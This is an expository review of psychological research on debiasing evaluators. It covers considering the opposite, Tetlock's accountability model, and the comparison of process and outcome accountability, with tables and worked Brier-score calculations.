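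Schwarz replied in the comments that he had no reason to doubt the pattern, since it matched many other studies, and that the theory doesn't predict how large the effect should be. He added that he had helped to plan the experiments but was not there when Sanna ran them. Schwarz's earlier review (2007) cites a 1997 study by Wänke, Bohner and Jurkowitsch for the general finding that more reasons can be less persuasive, so that finding does not depend on Sanna's data.

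On this evidence, backfire is plausible, but the size of the effect that Sanna and colleagues reported is not reliable. An easy precaution is to ask evaluators for one or two good reasons instead of a long list.

### Learning the method

Considering the opposite can also fail because evaluators never learn to do it properly. In *‘Consider the Opposite’*, van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues (2020) tested how well students learn the method. In their preregistered study, 132 university students first took a test of confirmation bias. One group then received no treatment, while the others watched a video explaining how to consider the opposite. Some of those who watched did nothing more, some also practised, and some practised with feedback, which was either just the correct answer or a worked example showing how to reach it.

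Students who received feedback scored significantly higher on a later set of confirmation-bias problems than students who did not. The kind of feedback made no difference, which suggests that students did not need to see the reasoning to learn it. The correct answer alone may have been enough to show them that their usual approach had failed. Most students in Wason's number task also did better after he told them their rule was wrong.

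No group did better than the others on problems involving other biases. The feedback may have taught students to recognise a particular kind of problem rather than a habit they would apply elsewhere. The study can't settle this, because the five groups had only about 26 students each and the first test was not very reliable. To address the reliability problem, the researchers ran an additional analysis on selected questions and found the same pattern.

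The benefit of feedback is consistent with a broader review of teaching about cognitive biases, led by Ghassani Swaryandini, which covered 53 studies with 10,941 participants. According to Scimex's *Change my mind*, the reviewers found that practice with feedback worked better than lessons that only explain what bias is. This is a problem because organisations would most likely present considering the opposite as one more line in a set of instructions. Many evaluators also work without the feedback that the students had. A risk analyst who estimates the probability of a once-in-a-century flood may never find out whether the estimate was any good.

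### A small effect on supplier ratings

Wong and Limongi (2024), in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, tested considering the opposite in an online experiment with 406 people who had evaluated suppliers for an average of more than six years. The task was close to their normal job. Like the experiment with the Opel Kadett, this one was about anchoring, so it is only indirect evidence about confirmation bias.

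Participants rated an invented toy supplier from 1 to 9 on cost, quality, service and delivery. Everyone read the same description of its recent performance. They also saw its scores from the year before, which differed between participants only on cost: some saw an 8 and others a 2. The instructions said that past performance did not necessarily indicate current performance, and that the four ratings were independent. Before rating the supplier, some participants gave two reasons why the old cost score was too high (if it was 8) or too low (if it was 2).

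In each cell of the table, the first figure is the average without the exercise and the second is the average with it.

| | Old cost score of 8 | Old cost score of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 6.21 → 5.75 | 4.58 → 4.76 |
| Quality | 6.21 → 5.75 | 5.41 → 5.78 |
| Service | 5.30 → 5.09 | 4.54 → 4.81 |
| Delivery | 6.22 → 6.10 | 5.74 → 6.10 |
| Chance of using the supplier again | 73.5% → 68.2% | 60.1% → 65.9% |

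Wong and Limongi report that considering the opposite helped people who had seen the high score to judge cost, quality and the chance of reuse, with effects of about 0.3 standard deviations. They found no significant effect on service or delivery, or on any measure among people who had seen the low score. They therefore recommend considering the opposite for high anchors and a different exercise for low anchors, in which people first imagine the best and worst possible suppliers and match them to the ends of the scale.

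The table doesn't support such a sharp division. All ten figures moved in the intended direction, and the chance of reuse moved slightly more after a low score (5.9 points) than after a high one (5.3 points). The change after a high score was significant, and the change after a low score narrowly missed significance. Together, they reduced the gap between the two groups from 13.4 points to 2.3.

But the successes are also less secure than they sound, because the reported p values match one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-sided test, none of the three would be significant, though the change in the cost rating would come close. The most natural reading is that the exercise has a small effect and the experiment was too small to measure it well. With about 68 people in each group, a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations would be significant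 only about half the time, even on the one-sided test. So some ratings would reach significance and others would not, even if the exercise affected them all equally.

The experiment can't show whether the ratings became more accurate. Everyone saw an old cost score, so there are no ratings made without one for comparison. People who give reasons why a score is too high may also lower their ratings because the question seems to call for it. The reduced gap shows that the old score had less influence, which is good if the score was irrelevant. In a real company, a supplier's past performance is usually informative, so the same exercise could make managers give it too little weight.

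### When lower confidence improves a judgment

Considering the opposite often makes people less confident. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often they are right, and the Brier score gives the exact condition.

Take an evaluator who answers yes-or-no questions and has confidence c in each answer. If the answer is right, the Brier score is (1 − c)². If it is wrong, the score is c². For an evaluator who is right with probability p, the expected score is:

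p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term depends only on how often the evaluator is right, so changing their confidence can't affect it. The other term is the squared distance between confidence and the probability of being right, so it is zero when the two are equal.

Now suppose that confidence falls from c to c′ while the answers stay the same. The score improves only if c′ is closer to p than c was. The point at equal distance from both is halfway between them, so the condition is:

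p < (c + c′) / 2

A drop in an evaluator's confidence from 90% to 70% helps if they are right less than 80% of the time and does harm if they are right more often.

| How often the evaluator is right | Brier score at 90% confidence | Brier score at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 85% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.11 |

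An evaluator who says 90% and is right 85% of the time is overconfident, but lowering their confidence to 70% makes their score worse, because it replaces a 5-point overestimate with a 15-point underestimate. Evidence that a group is overconfident therefore doesn't show that a remedy will help unless we also know how far it will lower their confidence. Bishop (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, makes the related point that if a bias is just a tendency to decide in a certain way, it need not lead to errors. For example, a habit of driving on the right is a mistake only in countries where people drive on the left.

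The same calculation applies to teams. Two testers might both report 90% confidence when one is right 65% of the time and the other 95%. If an exercise lowers both to 70%, the first tester's score improves by 0.06 and the second's worsens by 0.06. The average doesn't change, so a manager who looked only at the average would conclude that the exercise had done nothing, even though it has done harm if the manager relies mainly on the better tester.

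An organisation can use past cases with known outcomes to check which side of the break-even point its evaluators are on. Without such cases, it has to guess. The answer may also vary with the difficulty of the question. For example, if an evaluator is right 95% of the time on routine cases but 60% on unusual ones, the organisation should reserve the exercise for the unusual ones.

All of this assumes confidence falls by the same amount for right and wrong answers. A good counterargument should lower confidence more when the answer is wrong, because convincing objections should then be easier to find. Suppose an evaluator who is right 90% of the time starts at 90% confidence, and the exercise lowers this to 85% when they are right and 60% when they are wrong. Their expected score improves from 0.09 to 0.056, even though they are well above the break-even point for an equal fall and never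 change an answer.

The general-knowledge experiment by Koriat and colleagues gives mixed evidence on whether people's confidence falls mainly where it is too high. Listing reasons lowered average confidence by 2.3 points and improved the Brier score by 0.037. Lowering confidence by 2.3 points on every answer would have improved the score by only about 0.004, so most of the gain must have come from more selective changes in confidence or from better answers. But a strong objection lowered people's confidence no more than a weak one did, which suggests that they were not responding to the quality of the counterarguments.

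## How expecting to explain oneself changes a judgment

Evaluators who are told to consider the opposite know what to think about, while those who are held accountable only have a reason to care how their judgment will look to someone else. They must decide for themselves how to prepare. Some look for weaknesses in their own reasoning, while others work out what the other person would like to hear or collect arguments for what they have already said. Since the early 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied what determines which of these people do.

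### Tetlock's model

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger detailed and tested a model that Tetlock had proposed in 1985. The model assumes that people dislike mental effort and prefer judgments they can reach quickly and confidently. Under the model, how people react to expecting to explain themselves depends on whether they have already committed to a position and, if not, on whether they know what their audience thinks.

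If a tester has to tell a manager whether a product is safe, has no settled view, and knows that the manager wants to launch, the easiest course is to lean towards "safe". Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic. It saves the tester the work of weighing the evidence and makes conflict with the manager less likely. Tetlock and colleagues use the same idea to explain why negotiators find it harder to compromise when they have to justify the result to the group they represent, which usually wants them to be tough.

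A tester who doesn't know what the manager thinks can't avoid objections by agreeing with the manager, so the tester has to imagine the likely objections and check whether they can be answered. This is pre-emptive self-criticism. It resembles considering the opposite, except that nobody has to tell the tester to do it.

A tester who has already told the manager that the product is safe might look weak or incompetent if they change their mind. The model predicts that such a person will put most of their effort into defensive bolstering, gathering reasons for a position they have already committed to. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, cited by Tetlock and colleagues, people in charge of a failing policy were most likely to commit more resources to it when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

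People can also mix these responses, for example by guessing what an unknown audience thinks and moving partway towards that view while still preparing for objections.

### A conversation with a stranger

To test the model, Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some people answered anonymously. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of these people knew nothing about their partner's views, while others knew that their partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

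Half of the people in each condition spent five minutes writing down their thoughts on each issue before marking their opinions on a scale. The other half marked their opinions first, which committed them to a position.

Trained coders scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who writes only that capital punishment is barbaric scores 1. A score of 3 requires more than one consideration, for instance that some crimes deserve death but courts may execute an innocent person. To score higher, the writer must relate the considerations to each other, perhaps by saying when one outweighs the other.

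In the table, opinions run from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Partner with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal partner | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative partner | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

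Among people who wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinion, those who expected to talk to someone whose views they didn't know had the most complex thoughts, and those who knew the other person's views moved towards them. Among people who gave their opinion first, those who expected a conversation had less complex thoughts than those who did not.

Committing to an opinion did no measurable harm by itself. People with no audience scored about the same whether they gave their opinion before or after writing (1.64 and 1.56). Thinking became simpler only when people had committed to an opinion and also expected to defend it. So an organisation that makes its evaluators accountable only after they have taken a position may get more one-sided thinking than if it had not made them accountable at all.

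Everyone who was going to have a conversation knew about it before giving any opinion, yet some of them still bolstered. An organisation that announces a review at the outset might therefore still cause bolstering if it also asks evaluators for a provisional verdict on the first day.

In one result that went against the model, people moved towards their partner's views only after five minutes of writing. If conformity is a way to avoid thinking, they should have moved whether or not they'd had time to think. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that these people had tried to see the issues as their partner would and had partly adopted that view. If so, conformity is harder to guard against, because an evaluator who reaches the manager's opinion after careful thought won't feel that they have given in.

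Expecting to explain oneself to someone whose views are known may also make thinking more balanced. Most participants were liberal, and they listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Those who expected a conservative partner listed as balanced a mix of liberal and conservative thoughts as those who didn't know their partner's views. But they also changed their stated opinions to suit the partner, which people who didn't know their partner's views hardly did.

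The benefit was modest. Even the best group averaged 2.05, well short of the 3 given for clearly setting out two considerations. Capital punishment and tuition fees also have no agreed right answers, so the experiment could show how people thought but not whether they judged well.

### First impressions and checkable predictions

People often form an impression from the first few pieces of evidence and interpret the rest in light of it. Psychologists call this a primacy effect. It is an error because the order of the evidence should not affect a judgment. Two equally strong reports on opposite sides should cancel out, whichever comes first. The effect is close to confirmation bias, since the early evidence creates a belief that later evidence has to overcome.

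In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock gave people the evidence from a murder case in different orders and asked them how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Only some of them expected to have to justify their verdict. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that accountability eliminated the primacy effect and improved people's memory of the evidence. Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises the study as showing that people processed the evidence with less regard to their existing theories only if they knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves.

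Telling people late that they would have to explain their judgment probably failed because they had already interpreted the evidence. Someone who has taken an alibi for a clumsy lie remembers it that way, and thinking harder later will not recover the alibi as it was first presented. These people were not defending an earlier verdict, because they had not yet announced one.

The predictions in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) could be checked, so they offered a better test of accuracy than the murder case. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items from a personality questionnaire. They wrote a short sketch of each person, predicted that person's answers to 16 further items and said how confident they were. Some knew before seeing the first answers that they would have to justify their impressions, some found out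 only after seeing them, and some did not expect to justify anything.

Those who knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves wrote more complex sketches, made more accurate predictions and gave more realistic levels of confidence than either of the other groups. Tetlock and Boettger add that more complex thinking partly explained the improvements in accuracy and confidence. This makes sense because a reader who notices that someone enjoys parties but hates public speaking can make better predictions than one who sums that person up as outgoing and predicts the outgoing answer every time.

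Accountability does not always improve accuracy, however. In Ruscio's (2000) study of 112 people making clinical predictions, accountability improved how well they judged their own confidence under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. Ruscio notes that clinicians' predictions are generally less accurate than statistical ones. If the difficulty is knowing how much weight to give each symptom, reading the case notes more carefully may not help much, although it might still remind people how uncertain they should be.

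### The kind of audience that helps

Evaluators can be held accountable in very different ways. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, point out that an intelligence analyst might answer to peers or superiors, whose views the analyst may or may not know, and who may be collaborative or adversarial. Tetlock told Beck in an interview, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

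Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will be accountable, and if they don't know what the audience thinks. The experiments on murder evidence and political opinions show why. People who are told early can still read the evidence differently, and they can't simply adopt the audience's views if they don't know them.

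Their other conditions are that the audience should care about accuracy, be well informed, and ask more about how the evaluator reached the conclusion than about whether it proved right. Accuracy matters because evaluators prepare for the conversation they expect. If a manager wants the right answer, the best preparation is to look for mistakes, but if the manager wants reassurance, the evaluator can prepare that instead. Knowledge matters because a weak argument may satisfy someone who knows little about the subject, which gives the evaluator less need to find the weakness first.

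Finally, the evaluator should accept that the audience has a legitimate reason to ask. Beck quotes the review's warning that people who think an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may assert their views more strongly or stop engaging with the task. A safety tester might react this way even to good questions from the sales department.

These conditions can be hard to combine. The person who knows a product best is often its head of development, whose opinion of it is already widely known in the company. An outside reviewer's opinion is easier to keep unknown, but the reviewer may not know enough to spot a weak argument. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found evidence of the first problem when staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people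 they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

When an accountability arrangement works, it can be hard to tell which condition was responsible. Schuette and Fazio's participants, for example, expected to be compared with experts and also expected that they might have to justify themselves. Either expectation alone might have prevented biased assimilation.

### Different thoughts or different words

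Lerner and Tetlock also ask whether accountability changes what people think or only what they are willing to say. A tester who used to write "safe" and now writes "probably safe, with some reservations" may have found real grounds for doubt, or may have the same opinion as before and want to avoid an argument. Tetlock described to Beck an extreme case of the second kind, which he calls an elastic-band shift, where people shift toward the audience's position and return to their own once the audience has gone.

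The timing of accountability in the murder and personality experiments helps to separate the two possibilities. People told after reading the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment had as much reason to watch their words as people told beforehand. If accountability changed only words, late notice should have worked about as well as early notice, but it was less effective.

Tetlock and Boettger tested the question more directly with 160 students, who predicted the grade average of a student called Robert. All of them read that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read facts that other students had rated as useless for predicting grades, such as that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and described himself as cheerful. Others read further relevant facts, such as that he found his courses boring. Students were told that the information might not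 be useful, and that they should predict the average of 3.0 if they had no useful information.

The table shows how far the predictions were from 3.0 on average, in either direction.

| What students read | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

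Accountability evidently changed how students used the evidence, and did not only make them cautious. Caution alone should have brought their predictions closer to the average in every row, but this happened in the second and third rows and not in the first or last. When the extra facts supported a bold prediction, accountable students made a bolder one. A second task, in which the students estimated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, gave much the same pattern. In that task, extra facts pointing the same way moved accountable students one point further from the middle of an 11-point scale than other students.

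But this change made some predictions worse. An irrelevant fact should not change a prediction. Psychologists call the tendency to let such facts weaken a prediction the dilution effect. Irrelevant facts cut the distance between students' predictions and the average by 45% among those who were not accountable and by 82% among those who were.

The students' notes help explain why. One accountable student read that Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months, took this as a sign of emotional instability and concluded that his grades would suffer. Another decided that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial. They tried hard to use all the information in front of them, but this did not make them better at telling which facts mattered. An auditor or investigator with a thick file faces the same danger, since much of the file will be irrelevant.

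Complex thinking seems to be only part of the explanation. Students who wrote more complex impressions diluted their predictions more. When Tetlock and Boettger controlled for this complexity, the extra dilution among accountable students became weaker in both tasks but remained significant for Robert's grades.

### Errors that more effort does not correct

Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, predicts when accountability will help by distinguishing two sources of bias. Strategic biases occur because people sacrifice accuracy for speed or ease. Accountability makes accuracy matter more to them, so they put in more effort and the bias should shrink. Data-related biases come from the information people have, or from how they use what they remember. Accountability does not change what an evaluator knows or remembers, so extra effort is unlikely to help.

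Kennedy tested one bias of each kind with MBA students and professional auditors. The strategic one was recency, giving too much weight to the latest evidence. Accountability eliminated it among the students. The auditors showed none to begin with, and Kennedy suggests they had carried over habits from a job that constantly requires them to justify their work.

The data-related bias was the curse of knowledge, the inability to disregard information one already has. Suppose an auditor knows that a company went bankrupt and has to judge what a colleague could reasonably have concluded from its accounts a year earlier. The warning signs now look obvious, and concentrating harder doesn't let the auditor read the accounts like someone who doesn't know about the bankruptcy. Accountability did not reduce this bias in students or auditors.

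The curse of knowledge closely resembles hindsight bias, which people can reduce by thinking of other ways events could have turned out. Doing this brings new possibilities to mind, whereas expecting to explain themselves may only make people think more about the ones they already had in mind. So the two remedies may suit different problems.

Later work weakens Kennedy's suggestion about auditors' habits but supports her view of recency. In *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, Ashton and Kennedy (2002) found recency among staff auditors judging whether a company could stay in business, and eliminated it by having the auditors do a simple review of their own work. A career spent under scrutiny therefore does not reliably protect against recency. The result also suggests that evaluators may not need an audience to correct this kind of bias, if something makes them go over the evidence again.

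Confirmation bias doesn't fit neatly into either of Kennedy's categories. An evaluator who skips an opposing report to save time has a strategic bias, and may well read the report if they expect to face a well-informed critic. But many of Wason's students went wrong because they never thought of the useful test, and with more effort they could have just produced more triples that went up in twos.

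Laziness is an even less plausible explanation for biased assimilation, since the people in Edwards and Smith's experiments put extra work into refuting unwelcome arguments. They needed to put some of that effort into testing their own side's arguments. Accountability can make evaluators do this only if they expect a critic to attack the conclusion they favour, which is another reason the audience's views matter so much.

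### Later tests of the model

Most of the experiments behind the model are from the 1980s. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) searched for every experiment on accountability published up to 2016. They narrowed about 7,000 database records to 211 studies containing 266 experiments, on subjects from auditing and negotiation to job interviews. The experiments' most common finding was that accountable people took longer to decide.

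Longer decision times support the assumption that accountability makes people work harder, but they do not show that the extra work improves judgment. Someone inventing excuses for a decision also takes longer. An organisation that introduces a review and then sees its evaluators spend more time on each case cannot tell from this whether they are criticising their own reasoning or bolstering decisions they have already made.

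Having to justify a judgment sometimes has no effect on its quality. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) trained people to make numerical judgments from several cues and asked them, on randomly chosen trials, to justify how they reached their answers. The researchers expected this to harm judgments when the task depended on remembering earlier cases and to improve them when it depended on weighing the cues. In two experiments, it changed neither the accuracy of the judgments nor the mental process behind them. Tetlock's model has little bearing on such tasks, which involve no opinion to defend and little for a critic to dispute. Its predictions are clearer for contested questions.

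Politicians have to justify their judgments as part of the job. Christensen and Moynihan's *Motivated reasoning and policy information* used survey experiments to compare how elected politicians and the public interpret policy information. Both groups tended to read it in a way that suited their existing attitudes. Requiring politicians to justify their evaluations made them rely more on those attitudes and less on the information, so they became more likely to reach a wrong conclusion. Politicians also resisted attempts to correct the bias more than the public did.

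The third branch of the model predicts this result. Politicians have usually taken public positions and know what their supporters think, so asking them to justify a judgment encourages them to defend the party line. But there are other possible explanations. Politicians have more practice than most people at arguing for a position, and may find it easier to explain away an inconvenient figure. People who enjoy defending their opinions may also be more likely to go into politics. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary how committed the politicians were, for instance by including policies on which they had not yet taken a stand.

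## Being judged on the method or on the result

Suppose an evaluator tests a hospital's new scheduling system, finds no serious fault and recommends approval. Six months later the system fails. Under outcome accountability, the evaluator's manager asks only whether the recommendation proved right. Under process accountability, the manager asks how the evaluator reached it, for example which tests they ran and whether they disclosed the remaining risks in their report.

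The failure alone is weak evidence that the evaluator did a bad job. If 5% of the systems that careful evaluators approve later fail, compared with 10% of those that careless evaluators approve, one failure has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of carelessness. A manager who started at even odds should now think the evaluator 67% likely to be careless. A success is even weaker evidence, and should lower the manager's initial estimate only from 50% to 49%. A long record is more informative. Ten failures in 100 approvals would justify odds of about 8 to 1 that the evaluator is careless, but someone who assesses three large systems a year would need more than 30 years to reach 100.

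In their review, Lerner and Tetlock favoured audiences who ask about the method, and most of the laboratory evidence at the time supported that view. Later evidence is more mixed.

### Letting go of a failing project

When the first complaints about the scheduling system arrive, the hospital may ask the same evaluator whether to keep it. People in this position sometimes put more money or effort into a choice because they made it themselves, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

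Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a project was failing. Three worked best: making a bad result less threatening, setting minimum targets that would lead to a change of policy if missed, and judging people on how they made their decisions. Judging them on results tended to make them stick with the project longer. A plausible reason is that people judged on results can escape blame only if the project recovers, and giving up rules that out. If they are judged on their method instead, they can stop and explain why.

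FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to reproduce the finding about accountability, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), and records it as failed. They first ran an experiment with materials and a procedure as close to the original as they could manage, then a larger one with a stronger form of accountability. Neither kind of accountability had an effect in either experiment.

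Escalation can be hard to produce in an experiment. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) describes an attempt to repeat Staw's original 1976 demonstration with 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects. If participants don't cling to a losing choice, there is no escalation for accountability to reduce.

Moser, Wolff and Soucek, in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, found more support for judging people on their method, but only after a delay. In their simulation, 76 students played managers at a chemical company who were mentoring a trainee. At each of eight stages, they could read messages about him, most of them unfavourable, before deciding whether to keep, dismiss or transfer him. Some students read that they had chosen the trainee themselves, and some of these also expected to explain to a committee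 of experts how they made their decisions.

Process accountability made students more willing to give up on the trainee, Mayer, mainly in the later stages. Moser and colleagues explain that people who must show they gathered information carefully need time to do so, and they keep the trainee in the meantime. Waiting also commits them further. Accountability helped students choose messages more even-handedly, but this benefit faded over the stages. A hospital that demands a thorough investigation before withdrawing a faulty system could run into the same problem. Agreeing on minimum targets before the system goes into use would limit how long the investigation can delay a decision.

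### The laboratory case for judging the method

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) studied the quality of judgments more directly, by having people judge the attitudes of others. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), people in the study gave better-calibrated probabilities under process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure without advice on how to do it. They also suggested that process accountability is less stressful, because people know they will be safe if they use a method they can defend.

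The advantage of process accountability seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when each cue could be weighed separately, but not when the cues had to be read in combination. A tester's work can involve either kind of judgment. Crashes and slow responses can be added up as separate faults, but a missing log file may be harmless in one system and alarming in another that handles drug doses.

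Patil and colleagues also argue that many of the laboratory comparisons were uneven. People under process accountability usually did not know which methods their judges approved of, while people under outcome accountability often knew the standard, such as the predictions of a statistical model. Tetlock's experiments on political opinions had shown that not knowing what an audience wants encourages pre-emptive self-criticism, so the benefit of process accountability may have come from the uncertainty. An organisation that gives its evaluators a detailed checklist removes that uncertainty, and they can satisfy the checklist without asking what a critic would say.

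The two conditions often differed in tone as well. Researchers typically told process-accountable participants that someone would interview them about how they had made their decisions, which suggests interest in their thinking. In several studies, including the one by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, outcome-accountable participants had no interview and just received money for good results. Patil and colleagues suspect that part of the difference came from how much respect participants felt the researchers showed them.

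### Ten months of forecasting

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the standards over a much longer period, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to outcome accountability, process accountability or an equal mixture of the two. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams. Over ten months, participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could update each forecast until the question closed.

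Everyone first took 90 minutes of training in methods such as starting from how often similar events had happened before and revising forecasts as news came in. The researchers then told the outcome group that only accuracy mattered. The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half the score measured activity, including how many forecasts people made per question and how many links they cited. For the other half, trained forecasters from outside the experiment rated how useful people's written reasons were and how well they applied the training, without seeing the accompanying forecasts.

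The table gives Brier scores for the average forecast of each group. Chang and colleagues add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so scores on yes-or-no questions are twice as large as on the scale used so far, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

| Standard | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Mixed | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

The process group did significantly worse than both of the others. Among individual forecasters, the gap between outcome and process was smaller, at 0.018, and only just significant. Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to do better at first, while people were still learning, but individuals under the two standards were about equally accurate on early questions, and the outcome group was more accurate on later ones.

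Chang and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results to the task. Most laboratory experiments had lasted a single session and used stable problems for which the researchers knew the answer and a good way to reach it. World events depend more on chance, and a method that worked in the autumn may not work in the spring. People judged on results can try different approaches and keep the ones that work, while those judged on their method have a reason to stick to the guidelines.

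Another possible explanation is that the outcome group had better feedback. They saw their accuracy scores whenever a question closed, about three times a month. The process group learned how events had turned out but got a detailed breakdown of their accuracy scores only after the season ended. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being responsible for accuracy from that of seeing your own accuracy. Feedback also made the difference when van Brussel and colleagues taught students to consider the opposite.

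The process group's poor performance is surprising because the researchers had chosen the activity measures by finding which habits went with accuracy in the tournament's first three years. Within all three groups, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more often were also more accurate. But a habit can accompany accuracy without causing it. Someone who follows a crisis closely will revise their forecast often, but a forecaster can also revise often to improve a process score without knowing much about the crisis. Deliberate gaming would have been difficult because the researchers did not disclose the exact measures, though forecasters knew in general terms how the scoring worked.

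Chang and colleagues also report that a group with no accountability scored 0.411, compared with 0.282 for outcome-accountable forecasters on the same separate platform. This comparison is less trustworthy because the unaccountable group had no training or feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that the two groups were not well matched. The lack of feedback might explain the gap, but the lack of training probably does not, since untrained forecasters in the main experiment did as well under outcome accountability (0.269) as trained ones.

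Process accountability made people's written reasons more persuasive. Raters changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading reasons from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the mixed group and 8.2% for the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the reasons came from. The mixed standard gave up little accuracy and kept most of the gain in persuasiveness, which is useful if an evaluator's report has to convince other people.

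The tournament was an unusually good place to learn from results because its more than 130 questions all had clear answers, whereas the hospital's evaluator may wait years for a few ambiguous results. Accountability for results is also not always the better choice when chance plays a larger part. In the experiments in *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

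### How each standard goes wrong

Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for and against both standards in their chapter on intelligence analysts. They use a simple model from economics to show why outcome accountability can be unfair. An analyst produces work of value y = a + e, where a is the analyst's effort and e is luck. The analyst's pay is w = s + by, where s is a fixed salary and b is the bonus rate. Putting the two together gives:

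w = s + ba + be

The last term is a reward or penalty for luck. The more that results depend on luck, the more analysts should prefer a fixed salary with no bonus, which the model assumes under process accountability. But setting b to zero also removes the reward for effort that improves results. An employer's preference is harder to predict because it wants to reward skill rather than luck, but may also be tempted to pass the blame for mistakes down to the analysts when results are very uncertain.

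Outcome standards also encourage people to improve the score without improving the work. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying for services they had not yet received, which harmed the company as a whole. Analysts could similarly raise their accuracy scores by taking on easy questions, such as whether it will rain in Phoenix on a summer day, or by persuading their managers to count a wrong forecast as right but early.

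In some cases nobody can tell whether the judgment was right. A warning may prompt action that prevents the disaster, which makes the warning look mistaken. Tetlock and Mellers mention the continuing argument over the Y2K computer bug. They also point out that a forecast of a policy's effects can't be checked if the government chooses a different policy. Evaluators face this problem whenever they reject something. If the hospital's evaluator had advised against the scheduling system, nobody would have learned whether it would have failed.

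Advocates of outcome accountability reply that rough measures of accuracy are much better than none, and that process standards are easy to satisfy on paper. Analysts may spend their effort convincing superiors that they are rigorous, and reviewers may miss errors because they share the author's outlook or are afraid of someone senior. A good record of accuracy can protect a dissenter whose colleagues dismiss their methods as sloppy, whereas under a pure process standard those colleagues may decide what counts as sloppy.

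*Do the Right Thing*, Brown's study of a simulated advertising meeting, illustrates how much people's idea of a good method can depend on whom they answer to. Brown writes that in advertising agencies, supervisors in research and account service tend to prefer numbers and analysis, while those in creative departments tend to prefer empathy and personal judgment. Asking staff from different departments to justify their responses can lead each to favour their own department's way of deciding, which Brown calls policy bolstering. The group then finds it harder to agree, and its decision may be no better. A safety review by engineers, lawyers and doctors could have the same trouble if each has to satisfy their own profession.

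Evaluators who already think in the approved way have the least reason to question it. Patil and colleagues warn that strict process accountability can keep a poor method in use, because people can say that they followed it correctly. Outcome accountability makes people more willing to depart from a method. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, which Patil and colleagues cite, people held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to use a simple rule they had been given. Whether that is an advantage depends on how good the rule is.

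### Fewer errors or different ones

Accountability can change which errors evaluators make without reducing the total. Tetlock and Mellers explain this with signal detection theory, which treats the ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from the amount of evidence a person requires before raising an alarm. Their example is an analyst deciding which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. Some innocent countries look suspicious and some guilty ones look innocent, so some errors are unavoidable however much pressure the analyst is under.

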